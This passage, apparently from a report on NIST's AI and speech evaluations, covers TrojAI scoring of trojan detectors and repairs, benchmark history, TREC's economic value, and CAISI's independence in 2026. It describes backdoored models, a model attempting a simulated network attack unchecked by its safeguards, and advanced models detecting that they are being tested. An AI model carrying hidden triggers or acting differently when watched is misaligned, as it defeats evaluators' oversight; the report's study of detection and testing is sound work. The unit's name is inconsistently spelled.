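NIST compared the numbers with the ground truth and posted the score on the public leaderboard. The team also privately received a table of its correct and incorrect answers at each threshold, in steps of 0.01.

A team could submit again after roughly 12 hours, or longer if the server was busy. At that rate it could collect about 60 scores in a month, so NIST still needed the holdout set.

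From the ninth round, NIST also required containers to expose their adjustable settings and to include a mode for retraining on new example models. This let NIST test how much a detector's performance depended on its settings, and let others use the detector on models that its authors had never seen. NIST could also reuse the containers. When the third round opened, Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser at IARPA, told participants that every container still on Google Drive had already been run on the new test set. NIST's *License* let its staff run submitted containers in unpublished experiments and use what they learned to design later rounds.

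### Why NIST refused take-home tests

In DARPA's speech tests and in GALE, the teams had the test material at their own sites, and NIST had to trust them to follow the rules. In TrojAI, each team's software had to run in a container on NIST's server for hours without help. NIST could have sent out the hidden models and asked for a list of probabilities, which would have been easier for the teams because research software often works only while its author is watching and can fix problems.

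Reese and colleagues give two reasons why NIST refused to hand over the test models. A team with the models in its own office could adjust its method by hand for each one, or even solve the problem without the software. A researcher could also feed inputs to a model, look at the outputs and notice the trojan's behaviour. Either approach might give the right answer, but the programme was supposed to produce automatic tools for people who buy models, and a high score that depended on an expert's attention would have been weak evidence of how well such a tool worked. Keeping the models also let NIST use the same test set for teams that joined months later.

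NIST took on a security risk by running outside teams' programs on government computers. It required each team to name a contact at its institution and ran each submission in isolation from the others, without network access, but it did not inspect the containers. If a container failed to start, the team could waste an upload, wait for the next check of the account and then wait again for the error log, so NIST published a working example for teams to copy.

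### Scoring a detector

NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a probability according to how far it is from the truth. For one model, with p the detector's probability of a trojan:

cross-entropy = −ln(p) if the model is trojaned, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

The score is the average over all test models, and lower is better. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model, and so does not distinguish between them, scores 0.693. The target for the first round was half of that, 0.3465.

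The penalty for a wrong answer rises quickly with the detector's confidence. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned, the penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.30, and at 0.99 it is −ln(0.01) = 4.61. Suppose a detector is right about nine models out of ten. If it is 99 per cent confident every time, its average penalty is (9 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 10 = 0.47, which misses the target. If its developers cap its confidence at 90 per cent, the average falls to (9 × 0.105 + 2.30) / 10 = 0.33, which meets the target even though the detector is no better at finding trojans.

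According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were often correct but with the wrong degree of confidence, and teams spent considerable time on adjustments like this one. The metric also magnified errors in the labels. A detector that correctly gave a probability of 0.01 to each of the two mislabelled test models in the first round would have added 0.09 to its average, more than a quarter of what the target allowed.

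NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that five containers met the target on the test set. NIST then ran them on the holdout models, where three of them, from two teams, met the target again. NIST concluded that the teams as a group had not overfitted, and opened the next round.

The programme later made ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main metric. The curve plots the share of trojaned models that a detector catches against the share of clean ones it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. It is related to the DET curve that NIST used for speaker recognition. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

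Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, the trojaned model has the higher score in eight, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving all the scores would not change their order or the ROC-AUC, so teams no longer gained anything by adjusting their confidence.

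ROC-AUC does not require a detector to have a threshold, but a buyer needs one to decide which models to reject. In this example, a buyer who rejects every model that scores above 0.5 would accept one trojaned model and reject one clean one. A threshold of 0.35 would catch all three trojaned models and reject only one clean model, but the buyer could not tell that without knowing which models were trojaned. In the speaker recognition tests, teams had to fix their thresholds in advance.

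The score is also coarse when there are few models. The first round on large language models had six trojaned and six clean models, which make only 36 pairs, so changing the order of one pair moves the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. NIST added confidence intervals for cross-entropy to the leaderboard in the third round. It cautioned in *Results* that the scores describe a detector's performance only on the dataset in question, not its general quality.

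### Scoring a repair

In the mitigation rounds, teams had to return a repaired model instead of a probability. NIST then tested the model on inputs with and without the trigger. The main metric, Fidelity, multiplies the share of the trojan's effect that the repair removed by the share of normal accuracy that the model kept:

Fidelity = (trigger success before − trigger success after) / trigger success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

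Trigger success is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works. Suppose a repair cuts trigger success from 0.96 to 0.24 and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.72. It has removed (0.96 − 0.24) / 0.96 = 0.75 of the trojan's effect and kept 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 of the accuracy, so its Fidelity is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. Doing nothing scores 0, and removing the trojan completely without losing accuracy scores 1.

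Dividing by the original trigger success puts strong and weak trojans on the same scale. This mattered in the round on repairing language models, described in NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, because the team had deliberately planted trojans that worked about 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the time. The round had 2 training models and 21 hidden test models. The repair software had an hour per model and no access to the test prompts while it worked.

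A language model has no single accuracy figure, so NIST used the MMLU score. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a ruined model that guesses at random still scores about 0.25. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, one team's repaired models averaged 0.25 on MMLU and still had a Fidelity of 0.30. The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, and its models averaged 0.58 on MMLU. Repairs that left a model almost useless therefore still received some credit under Fidelity.

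Fidelity applies only to trojaned models, since a clean model has no trigger to suppress. NIST separately reported how the clean models performed after the same repair. Buyers need that figure too, because if they repair every model, they will also repair the clean ones.

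## Did outside scoring speed up the research, and at what cost?

Speech recognisers and search engines improved greatly while NIST was evaluating them. Outside scoring probably contributed, but computers, data and funding also grew in those years, and no one has separated the effects. The costs are easier to identify. From the mid-1990s, speech researchers complained that the tests discouraged new ideas. Sponsors also have to pay for data, staff and much engineering that is not research.

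### What improved

The clearest gains came on Resource Management, DARPA's first common speech task. With the word-pair grammar and unfamiliar speakers, the word error rate fell from about 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent in roughly four years, according to Lippmann's *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997). That is an average cut of about 35 per cent a year. On the much harder Switchboard telephone conversations, the rate fell from about 67 per cent to about 40 per cent by 1996.

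Progress in retrieval is harder to measure because scores from different years' collections are not comparable. Buckley and two colleagues got around this by testing each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that most systems had improved significantly by 1997, and that the Buckley group's own had gained 20 to 25 per cent a year on average. Four annual gains of that size would at least double a score. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the 1992 collection, since researchers had had its answers for years.

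Some of the work ended up in products. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, asked colleagues for advice on search, and they pointed him to a formula that William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC. Brewer built the Inktomi search engine on it.

### Putting a price on TREC

In 2008, NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to estimate TREC's economic return. Rowe and colleagues at RTI compared the real world with a hypothetical one without TREC. They considered asking researchers how much labour and material TREC had saved them, as earlier studies of NIST's programmes had done, but researchers found this hard to estimate. Many company researchers said that without TREC they would have done different research altogether.

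The team used contingent valuation instead, in which people state directly what something without a market price is worth to them. Environmental economists use it for things like clean air. The web survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to the research of the respondent's organisation. It raised the sum after a "yes" and lowered it after a "no", until the answer changed. The sum came from this formula:

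sum = (membership fee + researchers × annual cost of one researcher × percentage) × years of using TREC

The fee was the price of joining the Linguistic Data Consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. A researcher cost about $146,000 a year, and the percentage started at 50. A company with ten search researchers and five years of using TREC would therefore have been asked first whether TREC had contributed at least $4.7 million. A "yes" would have raised the figure to $6.1 million, and a "no" would have lowered it to $2.8 million.

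The survey drew 404 responses, and the team used the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations: 61 in universities, 28 in companies and four in government laboratories. The reported benefits came to $105 million between 1992 and 2009. The team also scaled them up to organisations that had not answered, in proportion to research spending, which gave $153 million. TREC had cost its funders $29 million, and participants had spent about $1 million on fees and travel. Discounting all the amounts to 1991 at 7 per cent a year gives these results:

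| | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported by respondents | $53.3 million | $15.9 million | $3.35 |
| Scaled up to other organisations | $80.7 million | $15.9 million | $5.07 |

These figures are based on respondents' estimates of what their organisations had gained. RTI recruited through the mailing lists of TREC and of the main professional society for retrieval researchers, and it acknowledged that the sample was "somewhat biased" towards people who had benefited. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million, so most of the total depends on the answers of at most 28 people. RTI also acknowledged that the first sum in a bidding game can influence the final answer. It assumed that nobody else would have started a similar conference, although it thought another agency might eventually have done so. It left out participants' labour because it reasoned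 that they would have spent the time on research anyway and that some had probably already subtracted it from their estimates.

The team also left out a possible benefit, the time people saved on web searches. Respondents thought that search engines had become 215 per cent faster at meeting a user's need between 1999 and 2009, and credited TREC with 32 per cent of the improvement. That would have saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours, but the team considered both percentages too subjective to use. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving retrieval research, but told RTI that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind the companies' own in size.

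The first ratio, $3.35 per dollar, would fall below 1 only if respondents had overstated their benefits more than threefold. TREC was therefore probably worth its cost to the researchers who used it, but the evidence does not support figures as precise as $3.35 and $5.07. NIST's website rounds them to $3 to $5 for every dollar invested and does not mention that they come from a survey of users.

### Why a common task might make progress add up

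Mark Liberman of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies much of the data for these tests, has argued for decades that they changed how research works. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), he credited the common task with thirty years of steady progress. In a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2011, he wrote that the method "began as an attempt to ensure against fraud". He thought its most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster communication between scientists.

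The statistician David Donoho called the common task, with a referee who holds back the test data, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He observed that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that have used it systematically, and he traced Google Translate and speech recognition on phones to it.

Donoho also reported Liberman's observation that error rates tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year, up to a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most progress comes from small improvements, and even a 1 per cent gain can be worth celebrating. With common data, teams can detect gains that small and adopt the changes that produced them from one another. Twenty changes that each remove 3 per cent of the remaining errors will together remove nearly half of the original errors.

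Donoho also thought a winning entry was essentially ready for use, because the competition had already tested it. But he noted that Netflix, which paid $1 million for the best method of predicting which films its customers would like, never used the winning algorithm.

### Cause and effect

Donoho's observation about successful fields suffers from selection bias. A common task is easiest to set up where correct answers are clear and examples are plentiful, and machine learning would probably have done well in such fields anyway. DARPA never ran two otherwise similar programmes, one with outside scoring and one without.

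Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think that Charles Wayne's emphasis on evaluation was the only way to win funding for such research in America in the mid-1980s. If they are right, scoring sped up the research, but partly because it helped the research get funded. A programme with the same money and no scoring might have done as well, but probably no one would have approved it.

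Benchmarks may have been partly a result of the field's growth, as well as a cause of it. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers in language processing remembered a small community in which "everybody knew each other" and DARPA's "patient money" came without required deliverables. They dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing fast. Some thought researchers had adopted benchmarks because the field had become too large to coordinate through personal contacts.

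Better computers could also explain faster progress, and they have little to do with NIST. Researchers had discussed deep neural networks for decades, but most considered them computationally impractical until they could be run on graphics processors, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025).

Lippmann attributes the fall in Switchboard's error rate to better methods and more training data, and the corpus had grown from 2 hours of speech to 240. The extra data is only partly a separate explanation from outside scoring, because providing shared data was one of the evaluator's jobs. NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations* makes the same point about retrieval, where the cost of obtaining and labelling documents had kept individual teams from building much larger collections.

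It is unclear whether the outside examiner mattered, or only the shared task and data. Machine learning researchers have mostly published their test sets and scored themselves, against the advice of statisticians. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, such benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". The TREC survey suggests something similar about test collections, which researchers can use for years without NIST scoring anything. Among respondents who had used the collections, 85 per cent rated them very important to their research, compared with 55 per cent of those who had attended the workshops.

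Shared data probably sped up research more than NIST's scoring did. The scoring matters more to a sponsor who has to decide which teams to drop.

### Ideas that make the score worse at first

Hervé Bourlard, a speech researcher, thought the pursuit of lower error rates was holding the field back. Bourlard's *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (1995) argues that the leading recognisers had been tuned for so many years that almost any sufficiently new approach would make them worse. The parts of a well-tuned system are adjusted to one another, so a new part may raise the error rate even if it would work better than the old one after the same amount of tuning. One idea that eventually improved recognition had first raised the error rate to 130 per cent. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a journal article under the same title.

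A DARPA performer that is tested every year, and may be dropped if it is the weakest team, has much less reason than a team with secure funding to try an idea that needs time to mature.

One solution is to run the old and new methods together. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues describe a recogniser for DARPA's broadcast news task that used a neural network and a new way of representing sound. They merged the new component's probabilities with those of conventional models, so the system could benefit from the new method without depending on it. Morgan was one of Bourlard's co-authors, so at least one of the critics found a way to pursue unusual ideas within a DARPA programme. However, merging favours ideas that can be added to an existing system over those that would replace it.

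An evaluator can also design tests that reward work on a particular weakness. DARPA's 1994 speech evaluation included *Wall Street Journal* sentences with car noise added at three levels. Without adaptation to noise, recognisers got more than 40 per cent of the words wrong at two of the levels. Lippmann reports that a recogniser with a good adaptation method got 12.8 per cent wrong at the worst level. A team working on noise could show a large gain on this test even if its score on clean speech had not changed.

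Contrastive runs, in which a team changes one component and keeps everything else the same, help to show how much that component contributes to a score. On Resource Management, the best recogniser had an error rate of 3.6 per cent with the word-pair grammar and 17 per cent without a grammar, so its accuracy depended heavily on information about which words were likely. Researchers had stopped making this comparison by the mid-1990s, because recognisers with vocabularies of 5,000 words or more needed too much computing to run without a grammar.

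### How far machines were behind people

A falling error rate does not show how close a system is to doing the job as well as a person. Lippmann, who worked at Lincoln Laboratory, one of the sites in DARPA's tests, collected results for machines and human listeners on the same or similar speech:

| Speech | Best machine error rate | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
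| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Resource Management, word-pair grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Resource Management, no grammar | 17% | 2% |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences with car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Switchboard telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |

The comparison between people and machines is uneven. The human figure of 0.1 per cent comes from one listener, who missed 3 words out of 2,561, and the figure of 2 per cent comes from nonsense sentences with a similar vocabulary. Some of the other human figures use a majority vote of several listeners, which removes mistakes caused by inattention. The machine figures are also flattering, because Lippmann took the best recogniser for each kind of speech, and recognisers tuned for one corpus generally did worse on others. The gap was smaller in some tests. On 40 *Wall Street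 Journal* sentences read by Americans, one recogniser made only about twice as many errors as people did.

The Resource Management scores, which came from read speech, made speech recognition look closer to solved than it was. In one experiment, people held telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser got 52.6 per cent of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8 per cent wrong in the readings, although the words were the same.

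DARPA and NIST responded to such weaknesses by making the tests harder. Lippmann needed the newer material for the comparison, and recognisers have improved a great deal since then. Adding a human baseline to a test also takes little work, and the one for car noise took 12 listeners and 113 sentences.

### Narrowing the field

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and a computational analysis of AI research to argue more broadly that benchmarking helped turn the field into an "epistemic monoculture" devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. They accept that this brought remarkable achievements, but think it also held back work on explainability, ethical harms and environmental efficiency.

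*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises part of Koch and Peterson's evidence. Several established approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly attribute this to benchmarks that measure little except accuracy, which deep learning can reliably raise by using more data and computing power. When a top publication requires a record score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

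The older methods may have faded simply because they worked less well. Deep learning had itself been an outsider. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, most machine learning researchers did not expect it to succeed, and the change is usually traced to the error rate that a neural network called AlexNet achieved on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012. A common test had let an unfashionable method convince sceptics, which is also some evidence against Bourlard's worry. However, AlexNet's improvement was very large, and a promising method that starts with a worse score gets no such recognition.

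Koch and Peterson's argument is stronger for subjects that have no accepted score, because a faster route to better accuracy does not help those subjects. Evaluators can respond by adding new tasks, as Pallett and colleagues did when they extended the broadcast news tests to retrieval and topic tracking. But new tasks vary in value. In the TREC survey, 77 per cent of those who had used the main text search task rated it very important to their research, compared with 31 per cent for the speech track and 16 per cent for the spam track.

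### What the sponsor pays for

TREC cost about $1.5 million a year between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. NIST paid $11.2 million of the total, other agencies such as the National Security Agency and the CIA paid $10.1 million, DARPA paid $5.9 million, and organisations outside government paid $1.9 million. DARPA spent $715,000 in 1991, a year before the first conference. Rowe and colleagues report that a document collection could take hundreds of hours to make and in some cases cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

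Test data can cost more when people have to judge the outputs, as in GALE, or when the evaluator has to build the test objects, as in TrojAI. TrojAI's test team used only about 40% of the models it trained.

NIST's staff also do work that participants hardly see. According to Pallett (1989), NIST prepared and scored the early speech tests and also put 4,200 recorded sentences on a CD-ROM, the first use of CD-ROMs for speech databases in the United States.

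Performers also spend time on the tests, and in a funded programme the sponsor pays for that time. TrojAI's teams had less time for research because they had to package their detectors for NIST's server. For TREC, the RTI study put the cost of attending the 2009 conference at $1,757 for registration and travel, but did not estimate the cost of the weeks of preparation. One respondent thought the conference spent too much time on methods for comparing systems and too little on how to make search better.

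## How independent is NIST as an evaluator?

NIST has been fairly independent of the teams it tests, but it has depended on its sponsors, which have provided much of the money, set the goals and decided what to do with the scores. In 2026, according to several news reports, the White House also took closer control of CAISI, the NIST unit that tests commercial AI models.

### Independence from the performers

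NIST sells no speech recognisers or trojan detectors and does not compete for DARPA's or IARPA's research money, so it has nothing to gain when one team beats another. In most of the programmes it scored, it also held the test answers itself and applied the same scoring rule to every team.

NIST also restricts how teams may use their scores. TREC participants may not base advertising on their results, and teams in the speaker recognition tests could present their own scores but not compare them with a rival's. A federal regulation forbids advertising that uses NIST's test results to suggest that NIST endorses a product. These rules stop companies from using NIST to sell their products and probably make organisations more willing to enter, but they limit what buyers can learn. A bank choosing a speaker recognition system could have seen the best curves from NIST's tests, but not which company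 had done badly.

The separation was never complete, because performers helped build many of the tests, including Resource Management and the later dictation tests. For the air travel task, several sites collected speech through a working group called MADCOW. According to Pallett, NIST took part in the group, screened and processed its recordings, and used them for a trial test in October 1991. A site could therefore have been more familiar than its rivals with the speech it had recorded.

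None of this seems to have given one team a large advantage. IBM had no obvious advantage under the translation metric it had designed. Teams generally have good reason to complain about a rule that favours a competitor, but not about a choice that suits nearly everyone, as TREC's bias towards title words did. Three NIST researchers helped to expose that bias, and their willingness to publish a flaw in a NIST collection counts in the agency's favour.

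### Independence from the sponsor

Sponsors paid for tests that NIST would probably not have funded alone. TREC had several funders, so it did not depend on DARPA's continued interest. IARPA was the only sponsor of Babel and TrojAI, and it decided how long each programme would run.

DARPA and IARPA sponsored NIST's evaluations and used the scores to decide which teams to keep. NIST therefore had a good reason to make its scores precise, and the agencies would notice if the scores were late or wrong.

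The sponsor decides what to measure, as DARPA did when it chose GALE's measure and targets. NIST can apply the rules fairly and still produce a flattering result if the sponsor has chosen an easy test. An evaluator may also start to share the sponsor's hopes. In October 1987, Pallett's wish to show progress influenced his choice of test sentences, although his choice made the test harder.

The best evidence of NIST's independence would be results that embarrassed a sponsor. NIST has published some unwelcome results, such as the weaker scores for visitors in the 1987 live tests and the high error rate on telephone speech in 2000. But these were only mildly embarrassing, and a high error rate is also an argument for funding more research.

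NIST seldom had to deliver worse news than that because it reported error rates, and the programme manager decided whether they amounted to failure. When BBN narrowly met GALE's text targets, for example, DARPA had to decide what to make of the result. Also, only some of the GALE and Babel scores are public, so the lack of a famous case in which NIST exposed a failed programme is weak evidence for or against its independence.

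### The White House and CAISSI

No administration seems to have taken much interest in word error rates, but commercial AI models are politically more important. The events of 2026 tested whether a NIST unit could measure those models independently of the government of the day. Those events did not directly involve ITL, the laboratory that ran the older evaluations.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). According to AI Law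 Wiki (2026), the agreements covered tests before release, some in classified settings. Later that month the department removed the details from its website without explanation.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns the hacking abilities of the most advanced models. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026) to two White House officials, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to build a classified process for measuring those abilities, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI was not one of the three bodies in charge.

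A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISSI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

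The security concern is serious, because a detailed account of what a model can do to a computer network might help an attacker choose which model to use. But it is a better reason to withhold some details than to withhold every report. Budd, a Republican who praised the NSA's expertise, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible".

Fall left in July, after about three months. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, described the departure as a resignation in one part of a letter to the Commerce Secretary and as an ousting in another. It was described as a resignation in an Associated Press report on the centre carried by ABC News. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre, so the same person now runs both the agency and its most politically exposed unit.

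Meanwhile the White House finished a framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models. Stanciuc reported on 4 August that companies could choose whether to take part (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). More than a month later the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy. Hale reported that the case involved allegations that the framework could be a cover for manipulation and corruption (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the group in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing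 Framework*).

At the end of August, the Commerce Department also weakened its own safeguards by deleting a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). The change followed a Census Bureau report with ties to a pro-Trump think tank and had no obvious connection with AI, but NIST is part of the same department.

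*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leadership needed to be closer to the people making AI policy. A senior Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If so, the White House was involved in running it before the June pause.

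The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might have findings altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

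Much of this account depends on anonymous sources. The exceptions are Burns's dismissal, the missing web page, the unpublished framework and the classified process under the executive order. The reported interference so far concerns who runs CAISI and what it may publish. Critics told the Associated Press they feared changes to the findings themselves, but the news agency did not report that any had been made.

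### What CAISSI has published since June

The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. Going by NIST's list of the centre's work and its separate notices, CAISSI has published at least five things since the June instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Chinese model |
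| After 14 August | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| Autumn | Guide to preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing | Good practice |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI | Test methods |

The last of these came out two weeks after the Associated Press report, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February.

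In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers told the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Another test, on exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, is public and came from Carnegie Mellon University, not CAISI.

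The list has no recent assessment of an American model. The model assessments NIST has listed since June 2025, when the centre stopped being the AI Safety Institute, all seem to concern Chinese models. Joint pre-release tests with the British institute appear further down, among work from the Biden years. The June pause may therefore have changed less than the headlines suggested, at least in what the public could read.

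There may be practical reasons as well as political ones. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testing an American company's closed model requires the company's help. For the Kimi comparison, the testers ran the closed American models with their safety systems switched off, which an outsider could not normally do. A company that allows this may not want a full public report on the results.

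Assessments of Chinese models have also become narrower. Under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, the centre was to publish, "as appropriate", its findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in these models. Khanna wrote in August, citing press reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing these findings, and asked Lutnick whether it would test for censorship and talking points in future.

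One-sided publication is a problem for a neutral evaluator even if every score is correct, because readers cannot compare how it treats the two sides. CAISSI's official duties also cast doubt on its neutrality, whereas NIST's speech group never had to promote one set of competitors over another. According to NIST, CAISSI must not only lead evaluations but also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

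### Tests that companies can refuse

DARPA and IARPA performers took NIST's tests because their contracts and future funding depended on them. Outside groups could choose whether to enter some of the tests, but the sponsor always had its funded teams to score. CAISI has no funded teams, and it gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements with their developers. This gives it a reason to avoid annoying the companies it tests, even if nobody asks it to be lenient.

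The companies have shown some goodwill, with OpenAI calling for a stronger CAISSI in June, about a week before news of the pause. That is a sign of trust in the centre's technical work, though developers also have less to fear from an evaluator that cannot compel them to do anything. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISSI. Neither institute has direct regulatory powers, but the British one has several times the funding and more than three times the staff, so the difference may reflect resources more than independence.

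An agreement to share models is also harder to sustain if another part of the government can use what the testers learn. In 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence. Companies may still hesitate to cooperate, even if the testers played little part in the decision.

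The classified process under the June order has a different weakness. Its benchmarks are supposed to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers are then asked to share those models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. In GALE, DARPA and NIST at least divided those roles. CISA may not be much of a check on the NSA either, because the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York.

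The Federation's remedy is to have federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. Its candidates include MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which supplied data or testing for GARD, Babel and TrojAI respectively. These centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, but not on money from AI developers. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose standard they were checking.

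### A regulator in the same department

Several bills would give CAISI's work a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where it would license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. By early December, according to a later article in Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals to create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law.

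Even a regulator in a separate office could change how companies treat NIST. A developer that shows CAISI a weakness today risks little from CAISI. If the same finding could keep a product off the market, the developer would have more reason to dispute the test and to share less voluntarily. But a legal duty to submit models would end the centre's dependence on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

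The older programmes offer some reassurance. Performers could lose their funding because of NIST's scores, yet they still worked with NIST on the rules and accepted its results, probably in part because DARPA or IARPA made the funding decisions. A regulator could take the sponsor's place, setting the thresholds and taking the blame, while NIST only did the measurement. Writing CAISSI's duties into law would also make it harder for a White House to redirect the centre informally. But a regulator in Commerce would still answer to a secretary appointed by the president, and most of the 2026 restrictions on CAISSI came from above NIST.

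## Can interpretability and robustness be scored in the same way?

NIST's approach to scoring speech recognition only partly suits interpretability and robustness. An outside evaluator could already score some narrow interpretability tasks in much the same way. Robustness has a clear score, but a fixed test set makes defences look far stronger than they are, so the evaluator needs people who keep attacking them. Advanced AI models also often detect that they are being tested, which speech recognisers never did.

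### Four conditions for a scorable task

Speech recognition and text retrieval suited common scoring for four reasons. First, people mostly agreed on the right answer. Two listeners will write down almost the same words from a clear recording, and disagreements among TREC's assessors hardly changed the ranking of systems. Second, scoring took little human work once the answer key existed, unlike in GALE, which needed human editors for every round. Third, the task stayed meaningful as the speech got harder, so NIST could use word error rate for more than a decade. Finally, the test material did not change in response to the systems being tested.

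| Condition | Speech and retrieval | Interpretability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed right answer | Yes, or nearly | No, unless the evaluator creates one | Usually, since an attack either works or fails |
| Cheap scoring | Yes, once the answer key exists | Yes if software investigates the model, no if people do | No, because good attackers are expensive |
| A task that keeps its meaning for years | Yes | Doubtful, because methods depend on the kind of model | The goal lasts, but any set of attacks soon dates |
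| Test material that does not react | Yes | Yes for simple models, less so for advanced ones | No, because attackers adapt to the defence |

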